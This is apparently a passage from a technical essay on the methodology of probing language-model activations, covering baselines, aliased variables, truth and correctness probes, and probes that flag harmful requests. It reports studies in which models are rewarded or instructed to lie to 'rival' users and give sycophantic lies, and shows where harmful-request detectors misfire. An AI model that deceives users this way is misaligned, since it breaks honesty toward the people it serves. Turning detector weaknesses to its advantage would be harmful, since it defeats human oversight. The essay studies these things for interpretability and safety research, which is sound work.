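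The boundary depends on the length of the training programs, because a grid after five commands can appear as a final grid only if some programs have exactly five commands. *Latent Causal Probing* gives the lengths as six to ten in its description of the corpus but as five to nine elsewhere, so it is unclear whether that grid can be a final one.

### The proof behind the accuracy gap

Let M be the true rules and M′ the alternative ones. M can affect a probe's accuracy in three ways: through the texts that train the model, through the labels that train the probe, and through the labels that test it. Only the first concerns what the model has learned. To isolate it, write acc(M₀, M₁) for the expected accuracy when the model learns from a world with rules M₀, and the researcher trains and tests the probe in a world with rules M₁. The effect carried by the model's training is

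acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

Here the probe's task stays the same, and only the world that trained the model changes. Measuring the effect directly means training a second model under M′, which is too expensive for large models. Jin and Rinard avoid this by requiring two conditions of a valid baseline:

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The first condition is that the alternative states must be at least as easy to read as the original ones when the model and the probe share the same rules. The second makes the same demand when their rules differ. It allows acc(M, M′) to replace acc(M′, M) in the expression for the effect. Because acc(M, M′) is at least as large, subtracting it can only make the result smaller:

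acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

The right-hand side needs only one trained model and two probes. If it is positive, the effect on the left is at least that large. By the first condition, the same gap is also a lower bound on the effect with the two worlds exchanged,

acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′),

so a positive result doesn't depend on which set of rules trained the model and which served as the baseline.

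Suppose a probe scores 70 per cent on the original states and 60 per cent on the alternative ones. If both conditions hold, the model's training accounts for at least 10 points. If a probe on a model trained under the alternative rules would have scored 55 per cent on the original states, the true effect is 15 points. The bound applies to expected accuracies, so the measured gap must be large compared with the variation between training runs.

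In this framework, changing the rules also changes any text that depends on them, including the final grids in the robot texts. In their earlier experiment with outputs shown, Jin and Rinard changed the labels but left the original output grids in the prompt, so the proof does not strictly cover the gaps they found. If the output grids are empty, the text is the same under both sets of rules and this problem does not arise.

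In *Latent Causal Probing*, subtracting the baseline reversed the ranking of two results. The first had a raw accuracy of about 51 per cent and a controlled score of about 15 per cent. The second had a higher raw accuracy, about 58 per cent, but a controlled score of only about 7 per cent. Going by raw accuracy, the second would have seemed better evidence of what the model had learned. But the controlled scores are lower bounds, so they don't show that the true effect was smaller in the second case.

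### When two worlds are the same up to renaming

Whether a baseline is valid seems to depend on acc(M′, M), which researchers hope to avoid measuring. Symmetry can help with robot programs, because the commands are arbitrary tokens and the corpus contains every sequence of a given length equally often. If the alternative rules are a one-to-one reassignment of the commands, a corpus from the alternative world is the original corpus with the commands renamed. A model trained on it from scratch is, on average, the original model with the same renaming. The two models are equally easy to probe for the states of their own worlds, so the first condition holds with equality.

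The second condition needs more care. Let π be the reassignment, so that under M_π each command *c* does what π(*c*) does under M. Reading the original states from a model trained under M_π is then the same problem as reading the states of the inverse reassignment from the original model:

acc(M_π, M) = acc(M, M_π⁻¹).

The second condition therefore becomes

acc(M, M_π) ≥ acc(M, M_π⁻¹).

If π swaps two commands, applying it twice restores the original, so π is its own inverse. The two sides are then equal, and the condition is guaranteed to hold.

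The main experiment in *Latent Causal Probing* uses a three-way cycle, for which this argument fails. Suppose "turn right" means "move", "move" means "turn left", and "turn left" means "turn right". The inverse runs the cycle the other way, so "turn right" means "turn left". The chosen direction may be harder to read than the other, in which case the second condition fails and the measured gap may exceed the true effect.

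The remedy is to train a third probe for the reverse cycle and subtract the higher of the two alternative scores. By the renaming argument, that direction must satisfy the condition. In an appendix to *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard instead exchange only two commands. That baseline meets the condition and gave nearly the same result as the cycle, so the main finding doesn't depend on the flaw in the symmetry argument.

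The adversarial rules in the earlier robot experiment lack this protection. Under them, two different commands turn the robot right and two others turn it left, so the reassignment isn't one-to-one and the adversarial world isn't a renamed version of the original.

### A valid baseline can still miss the encoding

Swapping left and right meets both conditions, but in *Latent Causal Probing* it produced no gap. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where the flipped rules produced tiny gaps when Jin and Rinard hid the outputs. A gap of zero is a valid lower bound, but it is weak evidence about the model if a probe can easily convert the original states into the alternative ones.

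The cups test has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Suppose "swap A and B" and "swap B and C" exchange meanings, and every text has six swaps. If the ball ends at A under the original rules, it also ends at A under the new ones. If it would have ended at B, it now ends at C, and vice versa. A probe could read the ball's final place under the original rules and apply this fixed conversion, so the gap would be zero even for a model that tracks the ball perfectly.

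This happens because an even number of swaps, such as six, can produce only three of the six possible arrangements of the cups. Each of the three leaves the ball in a different place, so the ball's place determines the whole arrangement, which in turn determines the arrangement under the new rules. The same is true for an odd number of swaps, and for any other one-to-one reassignment of the three swaps, as long as the probe has access to whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

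A fourth cup solves this. Suppose "swap A and B" and "swap C and D" exchange meanings, and the ball starts at A. Giving the instruction "swap B and C" twice leaves the ball at A under both sets of rules. Giving "swap C and D" and then "swap B and C" also leaves it at A under the original rules, but under the new ones it moves to B and then to C. The ball's position under the original rules therefore no longer determines its position under the new ones. Researchers can check this before training any probe by computing how well the alternative states can be predicted from the original states and the starting position. If the prediction is almost perfect, they need a different reassignment.

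Even a large gap does not establish exactly what the model encodes. A network might record only how many more right turns than left turns the robot has made, and the probe could combine this with the starting direction. The probe would then do better under the original rules even though the network had never computed the direction. The gap also does not show that the model uses what it encodes. Rinard says in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that the robot results are consistent with the model using its encoding to solve the tasks, but that the experiments were not designed to test this.

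### Text without another set of rules

The method requires alternative rules that give the same text a different meaning, and researchers can write such rules for programs. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that researchers can directly observe and manipulate the meaning of code, unlike that of natural language. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that it may be impossible to find an alternative for a property such as part of speech, because nobody can say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

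The symmetry argument depends on commands that are interchangeable before training. This condition is harder to meet with pretrained models, even for code, because ordinary text uses + and − in different ways. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly models' predictions depend on the usual meanings of operators. They kept the programs of a small C-like language but supplied formal rules that exchanged those meanings, so that x + y meant subtraction. The 11 models predicted a program's final values with up to 90 per cent accuracy under the standard rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with altered meanings and more complex programs.

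This test changes the prompt and examines the model's answers, whereas the control for probes keeps the activations and changes the labels. But it suggests that a pretrained model and a copy trained in a world with swapped operators would differ by more than a renaming. A researcher could still train a probe on alternative values of the variables in a program. The gap between its accuracy and that of a probe trained on the usual values would be evidence that the activations favour the usual rules, but it would not be a proven lower bound without a separate argument for the two conditions.

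Even the alternative labels are of little use for many properties of real software. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed two language models as they read files, edited code and ran tests to complete programming tasks. Linear probes on the activations at each step predicted whether the current program would pass all its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Rerunning the same projects with + and − exchanged would probably make almost all of them fail, so almost every program would get the same label and a probe would have almost nothing to learn.

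When Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels as a control, the AUC fell to 0.50. This rules out a faulty procedure, but the probe may still be detecting a syntactic record, which here could include the results of tests the agent had already run and read.

They also trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests several steps later, and found AUCs above chance up to about 25 steps ahead. They interpret this as anticipation of edits the agent has not yet made. But the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program will often be unchanged 25 steps later. A probe that reads only whether the current program works could then predict the later result better than chance. Jin and Rinard checked for this in the robot programs by comparing their probes for future states with a baseline that always predicts the true current state. One command ahead, the baseline scored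 83.9 per cent and the probe with two hidden layers scored 79.2. Two commands ahead, the probe scored slightly higher than the baseline, at 77.3 per cent against 75.6.

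## Testing where rival variables disagree

A probe that predicts whether an agent's program will work 25 steps later may only be detecting whether it works now, because the two usually match. To tell which one it detects, researchers can find or write examples where the two differ and test the probe on them.

Two variables are aliased if their values match throughout a dataset. Suppose people ask a model yes-or-no questions, and in every training example the true answer is also the one the speaker wants to hear. The labels for "truth" and "what the speaker wants to hear" are then identical, so training a probe on either gives the same weights. Testing on held-out examples or collecting more data of the same kind can't show which variable the probe tracks, because the labels match there too.

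| | Speaker wants "yes" | Speaker wants "no" |
|---|---|---|
| True answer is "yes" | Truth probe high, wish probe high | Truth probe high, wish probe low |
| True answer is "no" | Truth probe low, wish probe high | Truth probe low, wish probe low |

The training data fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where both readings predict the same scores. On the other two cells, a truth probe has an AUC of 1 for the true answer and a wish probe has an AUC of 0. A high score on those two cells is not enough, because a probe that reads the rival variable backwards would also rank them perfectly (Klein, 2026, *Decodability Is Not Validity*). That probe would fail on the training cells, so a good probe has to succeed on all four.

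Researchers first list the plausible rivals, such as the wording, how likely the text is, and the answer the model is about to give. They then build examples that separate each rival from the variable, and score the original probe on them. Next, they train a new probe on a mixture of all four cells. They also fit a probe in each context and test it, unchanged, in the other, because the variables may be aliased in only one of the contexts.

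### A probe fitted only on truthful answers

Jayabahu (2026) designed a game to address this problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so the secret bit and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials and always differ on rival trials. The model answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not identify either variable.

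Jayabahu rewarded some models for playing the game well and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. Linear probes then tried to recover the secret bit from the final layer, just before the answer. These are some of the AUCs on held-out rival trials:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
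| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe with an AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit must have an AUC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low AUC therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

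The ally trials can't determine which variable the probe picks up, and the result varied with the layer and the model. At some earlier layers, probes fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials perfectly by the secret bit, even in models where probes at later layers failed. Near the output, the feature that best separates ally trials seems to follow the answer, which reverses for rivals. The last two models in the table had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes did not reverse. Because the Gemma model almost always gave the prescribed answer, the experiment can't show whether its reversed probe followed the actual answer or the prescribed one.

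The probe fitted on both kinds of trial can't rely on the answer, either alone or combined with the user's role. The bit equals the answer for allies and the opposite of the answer for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role reproduces that pattern. The bit must therefore be linearly readable from the activations in some other form. However, this probe had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the other probe, and they included labelled rival trials. The comparison shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two variables.

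The probe may also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule. In Gemma, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but it stayed at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the most striking result still depends on a bit stated in the prompt.

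### Rivals that agree only most of the time

When two variables partly agree, a probe can measure a mixture of them. Suppose truth T and the speaker's wish N are each 0 or 1, and a probe's score is T + 0.5N. True examples score 1 or 1.5 and false ones score 0 or 0.5, so the AUC for T is 1 even on examples where T and N disagree. But changing N alone still moves the score half as much as changing T alone. To detect this, Klein edited texts so that only the rival variable changed, then measured the shift in score as a fraction of the gap between the average scores for T = 1 and T = 0.

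In restaurant reviews, T was whether the customer liked the service and N was whether they liked the food. When T and N agreed in 90 per cent of the training examples, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.966. Among probes statistically equivalent to it, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap.

When Klein balanced the training data so that the two opinions were uncorrelated, the typical net shift fell to 7 per cent. Individual scores still moved by about 25 per cent in one direction or the other, compared with 6 per cent when the edits only replaced neutral words with synonyms. Two language models checked the edits for unintended changes and agreed on only 41 per cent of the food edits, so the edits Klein used may not be typical.

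The correlation in the probe's training data matters more here than any natural association with sentiment. In Amazon reviews, first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while negations are more common in negative ones. After Klein gave both the same artificial correlation with sentiment, first-person edits typically moved the sentiment score by 12 to 17 per cent and negation edits by 5 to 6 per cent.

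Researchers can also reverse the usual direction and predict activations from variables. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts them from several features together, then removes each feature to measure how much worse the prediction becomes. The effect attributed to grammatical category is therefore only what word identity leaves unexplained. This helps separate correlated variables but not completely aliased ones, because either one can replace the other in the prediction.

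### Probes for malicious requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that detect harmful requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned requests fill an off-diagonal cell, with harmless content in the form of a harmful request. The table gives accuracy in per cent for probes trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca:

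| Model | Original data | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

All the cleaned requests are harmless, so at 24 per cent accuracy the probe wrongly flagged 76 per cent of them. On Gemma, three types of classifier all scored about 99 per cent on the original data and 23 to 30 per cent on the cleaned requests. Paraphrasing the cleaned requests removed most of the false alarms, which suggests that the probes were responding to their phrasing. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

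Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness, and that this weakness is inherent to probing. Their evidence strongly supports the first conclusion. The second is less certain, because all their classifiers learned from data in which harm and phrasing nearly always went together. The models can tell harmful from harmless prompts on such data, since they classified at least 96.5 per cent of ordinary prompts correctly when asked. Training a probe with cleaned requests among its harmless examples would test whether a linear probe can separate harm from phrasing. Tsatsos's probes, which beat text classifiers on XSTest, suggest that it partly can.

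The probes also missed harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets. A probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained on the Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions datasets, was 99.4 per cent accurate on familiar data but detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Phrasing may again be the reason. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would classify harmful instructions as safe.

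### The case for a shared truth direction

If a model represents truth the same way for every subject, a probe trained on one subject should work on the others. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested this on Llama-2-13B-chat with about 1,500 linear probes and 18 datasets. In the middle and late layers, 36 per cent of the probes reached more than 80 per cent of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. The best of them averaged 92.8 per cent. This measure makes weak probes look better than they are. If the best probe on a balanced yes-or-no dataset is right 95 per cent of the time, guessing recovers 53 per cent of its accuracy.

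A probe might succeed on all these datasets by detecting how likely a statement is, since true statements are often more likely than false ones. Negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China" help to separate truth from likelihood. In a comment on the post, one of the creators of these statements reported a correlation of −0.63 between the statements' truth and the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns them. Truth probes still often transferred to these statements, so likelihood can't fully explain their success.

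*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports further support for a shared direction in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUC of 0.96 on factual statements about cities, which are worded very differently from the equations.

### The evidence against it

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on new statements of that kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. We would expect this from a probe that detects whether the city and country belong together, because a statement that they do not is false when they do. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative statements worked on negated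 ones too.

Another rival is the model's own opinion of an answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer maths questions and name actors in films, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. This gives four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

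Lu first computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. When transferred from maths to films or from films to maths, this direction ranked group C above group B in all eight comparisons, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Although fitted to correctness, it matched the model's judgements when the two disagreed.

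Lu then estimated separate directions for judgement and correctness from the average activations μ of the four groups:

W_judgement = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correctness = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)].

On groups B and C in the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.167 to 0.441, below chance. The correctness direction also scored below chance in seven of eight tests within a single subject, so transfer between subjects is not the only problem.

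Averaging over the groups separates the two labels, but the directions can still overlap. In Lu's simplified model, correctness adds ±*a***u** to the activations and judgement adds ±*b***v**. The average difference between B and C, measured along W_correctness = 2*a***u**, is then

4*a*²|**u**|² − 4*ab*(**u** · **v**).

This is negative if judgement has a large enough effect and its direction overlaps with that of correctness. So the activations can contain some information about correctness even when the score is below chance. Lu's cases also come from questions that a model gets right only some of the time, and they involve confident judgements, so they don't show how often judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use.

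*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes almost completely failed, with AUCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the user's expectations and counted as a lie. On that test, a probe for literal truth should have an AUC near 0 and a probe for meeting expectations an AUC near 1, so 0.55 matches neither.

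A probe trained on all these domains together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists, even though probes trained on single domains fail to find it. They acknowledge that this direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones. If truth lies along direction **u** in one domain and an unrelated direction **v** in another, a probe using **u** + **v** can work in both. When they erased the linear information about one type of truth, probes trained on the other types still worked perfectly on their own domains, which shows that there is more than one direction.

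Neither kind of direction necessarily influences what the model says. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that only a truthfulness probe weighted heavily, the removal mainly disturbed the probe's readings.

### What a failed transfer can mean

When a probe fails in a new context, the variable may be absent there, the model may encode it differently, or it may encode it in the same way and the original probe was a poor fit. Two further tests help to separate these explanations:

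| Explanation | Fit a new probe in the new context | Fit on several contexts and test on one left out |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is absent | Fails | Fails |
| Each context has its own encoding | Succeeds | Fails |
| One encoding, badly fitted probe | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The new probe has to beat the text and untrained-network baselines, or its success may come from the input. If the probe fails, the variable may still be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Failure on the held-out context may also mean that the training contexts were too similar to separate the variable from its rivals.

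Poulis and colleagues trained a probe to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, but a new probe trained on those longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present. The first probe may have learned something else from the short lists, because they can be judged by checking the two cities separately, without any real counting.

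Jayabahu gives an example of a badly fitted probe. Llama-3.1-8B played the ally and rival game under different wordings of the instruction to deceive. For one wording, a new probe fitted on that wording's ally trials had an AUC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe fitted under another wording scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials. The secret bit was still available in a form shared by ally and rival trials, but the new probe had picked up a different feature.

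A second case looks more like separate encodings. In Gemma, a probe fitted on ally and rival trials that stated the bit had an AUC as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit. A probe fitted on the inferred bit reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu also fitted a probe for the inferred bit on two templates and tested it on two others. It scored 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28, so the encoding was largely shared between these closely related tasks.

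A poor fit can also come from noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, put much of their weight on directions in which the activations barely vary. The link between these directions and the variable may be due to chance, so researchers can check whether the link reappears in a separate sample of prompts.

Such directions also make it hard to compare probes by the angle between their weight vectors. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well they transferred. Their alternative explained 98 per cent:

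w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, which is why it predicts transfer so well. Two probes can therefore point in nearly unrelated directions and still give almost the same readings.

### When researchers can't build the conflicting cases

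A language model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, which inflates its score. To detect such contamination, researchers can train a probe to separate the suspect questions from questions the model has not seen. But the two sets often come from different periods or sources, so they also differ in topic and style, and the probe may be detecting those differences instead. Researchers who control the model's training can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which questions to include, but others usually can't.

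In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tries to subtract what the surface difference between the two sets explains. Simply subtracting a text classifier's accuracy did not work. In simulations without contamination, the false positive rate rose from 3 to 99 per cent as the classifier received more features, because the extra features made it less accurate and so reduced the amount subtracted.

Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

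T = Σ *w*ₗ(accuracyₗ − placeboₗ).

The weights *w*ₗ sum to zero, so a baseline that is the same at every layer cancels out. The placebo is the accuracy of the same kind of probe at separating two groups of unseen questions, chosen to differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do. Contamination can't explain any pattern in how this accuracy varies across layers.

This worked in simulations. Six tests on real Pythia models confirmed that a correction was needed, because the placebo's accuracy varied across layers, especially when the two sets differed more on the surface. But the correction was very noisy. In four tests on deliberately contaminated models, repeating the placebo with different random splits gave results that varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used to judge significance. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745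 once Braun included this variation. The protocol therefore found no contamination even in models known to have seen the questions, so its negative results on other models are weak evidence that those models had not seen them.

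## Testing whether the variable explains the model's successes and failures

Researchers running the cups test would drop the claim that a model tracks the ball if the model's answers were no more accurate when the probe is right than when it is wrong. But higher accuracy when the probe is right is not enough to establish the claim, because some texts may be hard for both the model and the probe. The two would then tend to fail together even if the model never used what the probe reads.

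There are two ways to link activations to performance. One is to train a probe on a variable that should explain the answers, such as the ball's position, and check whether the model answers correctly when the probe finds the right value. The other is to train a success probe, which predicts whether the model's answer is correct. A success probe can be useful, for example to send difficult questions to a larger model. But it may work by detecting long questions, rare words or low confidence, so its accuracy is not evidence about what produces the right answers.

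### How difficulty creates a link

Suppose a test has 700 easy items and 300 hard ones. The probe decodes the variable correctly on 90 per cent of the easy items and 30 per cent of the hard ones. The model answers correctly at the same rates, and within each group its successes are independent of the probe's.

| Items | Model right when decoding succeeds | Model right when decoding fails |
|---|---|---|
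| Easy | 567 of 630 (90%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Hard | 27 of 90 (30%) | 63 of 210 (30%) |
| All | 594 of 720 (82.5%) | 126 of 280 (45%) |

Within each difficulty group, the model's accuracy is unrelated to whether decoding succeeds. Over all items, accuracy is 37.5 points higher when decoding succeeds because 87.5 per cent of the correctly decoded items are easy, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

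The remedy is to compare items of equal difficulty. If *w_g* is the share of items at difficulty level *g*, the matched difference is

Σ *w_g* [P(right | decoded, *g*) − P(right | not decoded, *g*)].

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.

If the difficulty groups are too broad, the harder items within a group can still produce a false link. Matching on something that the variable itself affects could hide a real effect. In the cups test, the number of swaps is a safe measure to match on because the text fixes it. Matching on the model's confidence in its answer would be unsafe, because losing track of the ball would probably lower that confidence.

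When a model samples its answers, researchers can compare several attempts at the same problem. Miglani and colleagues calculate how often a passing attempt gets a higher probe score than a failing attempt at the same problem, then average over problems. This holds the problem fixed, but it only works for problems the model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

Progress during training can also create a false link between probe scores and performance. This may have happened in the robot-program model, where probe scores and the share of correct programs rose together. Differences between models can create a false link as well, since a better model may do better on almost any probe and almost any task.

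### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether syntax probes predict grammatical ability across 32 language models. They measured ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For example, one pair contains "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

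They trained three linear syntax probes. The main one learns a matrix B so that the squared distance

‖B(*h_i* − *h_j*)‖²

between the activations of words *i* and *j* matches the number of links between those words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Joining the words so that the total distance is as small as possible gives a predicted tree. The probe's score is the share of true links that this tree contains.

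A model with better activations in general might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, whether or not it relies on syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech. They then fitted each model's accuracy to its syntax score, with and without the control:

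accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × syntax score + β₂ × control score.

None of the three syntax scores significantly predicted accuracy on the full benchmark. The main probe's score explained only about 5 per cent of the variance in accuracy between models. Accuracy was significantly linked to a syntax score in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words such as "herself" with what they refer to. The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, another of the 13 areas, even though it was trained on a task that had nothing to do with syntax.

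The researchers also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets, checking whether the main probe recovered the link most relevant to each pair, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". For most models, the probe's success on this link matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time in three of the four sets.

A match includes cases where both fail. If the probe is right with probability *p* and the model with probability *q*, independently, they match with probability

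*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When the probe's accuracy *p* is one half, unrelated errors would make the probe and the model match on 50 per cent of items, regardless of the model's accuracy. The observed rates are therefore about what unrelated errors would produce for a probe with accuracy near one half. A higher rate would not have established a link either. In the example with easy and hard items, the probe and the model match on 74.8 per cent of items.

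Agarwal and colleagues then compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs that a model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. In over 85 per cent of the 67 sets, the two distributions overlapped substantially for most models. Only eight sets had significantly higher scores for the correct pairs in at least five models.

They go too far in arguing that this lack of predictive power makes it unnecessary to ask whether the models use the syntax that the probes find. If all 32 models used syntax equally well, differences in their accuracy would have other causes, and a syntax probe could not predict them. Accuracy on the full benchmark also varied by only about ten percentage points between models, so there was little variation to predict. The results for individual sentences are stronger evidence against these probes, but a model could still use grammatical structure in a form that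 they don't capture.

### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

The networks that encoded unneeded properties in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained some of them only on sentences with past-tense main verbs, and others on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives a probe's accuracy at recovering tense from one type of recurrent network, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

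| Word embeddings at the start | Ordinary training data | Past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

The pretrained embeddings, which already contained information about tense, made much more difference than the training data. The probe could not succeed by memorising verbs, because its training and test data shared no target verbs.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random, so its presence was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. The researchers suggest that networks with less capacity may keep less irrelevant information.

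Even a property the model doesn't use could predict its success, because a long or unusual sentence might make the property harder to decode and the task harder to perform.

### Probes trained on success

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct from its activations before it begins to answer. On mathematics problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used the words in the question and 0.61 for one that used only its length. The words were more informative on coding problems, where the best word classifier reached 0.86 and the best probe 0.91.

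The researchers also had difficulty ratings for competition problems, based on the results of secondary-school students. They trained one set of probes to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model itself solved each problem. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true values:

| Model | Human difficulty: probe / words | Model's success rate: probe / words |
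|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.40 / 0.25 |

Human difficulty ratings were easier to decode than the model's own success in every case. But for GPT-OSS-20B, the probe for the model's own success predicted which problems the model would fail better than the human ratings did. How easily a probe can decode a variable is therefore a poor guide to how relevant it is to performance.

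Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that information about success becomes less accessible as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer. But their text baseline's performance declined along with the probe's, and the gap between them stayed between 0.15 and 0.19. Success itself may therefore have become harder to predict, with no loss of information in the activations. The labels for this model were also noisy, because the researchers estimated its success rates from only five attempts per problem, compared with 50 for the Qwen models.

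A success probe can also detect a feature of the dataset. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets most of the first group right and most of the second wrong, so a probe for correctness may only be detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure questions about older facts that the model gets wrong helps to show whether the probe detects correctness or dates.

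Even when a probe predicts wrong answers, those answers can be wrong for different reasons. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish problems beyond a model's ability, failures that another attempt would fix, and solutions that one bad step makes unrecoverable. They identified these cases by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning.

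On a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, the success probe had an AUC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the reasoning text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77. The probe's lead of 0.04 was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe missed 81 per cent of the solutions that a single step had ruined, but only 47 per cent of the failures that another attempt would fix.

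This ordering depended on the probe's training. In 76 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, the success probe rated a solution ruined by one step as more likely to be correct than a failure that another attempt would fix. A probe trained on the same activations, but with different labels and a different procedure, did so in 40 per cent of pairs. The success probe's errors therefore cannot show that the model itself treats one type of failure as closer to success.

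### Two answers to the same question

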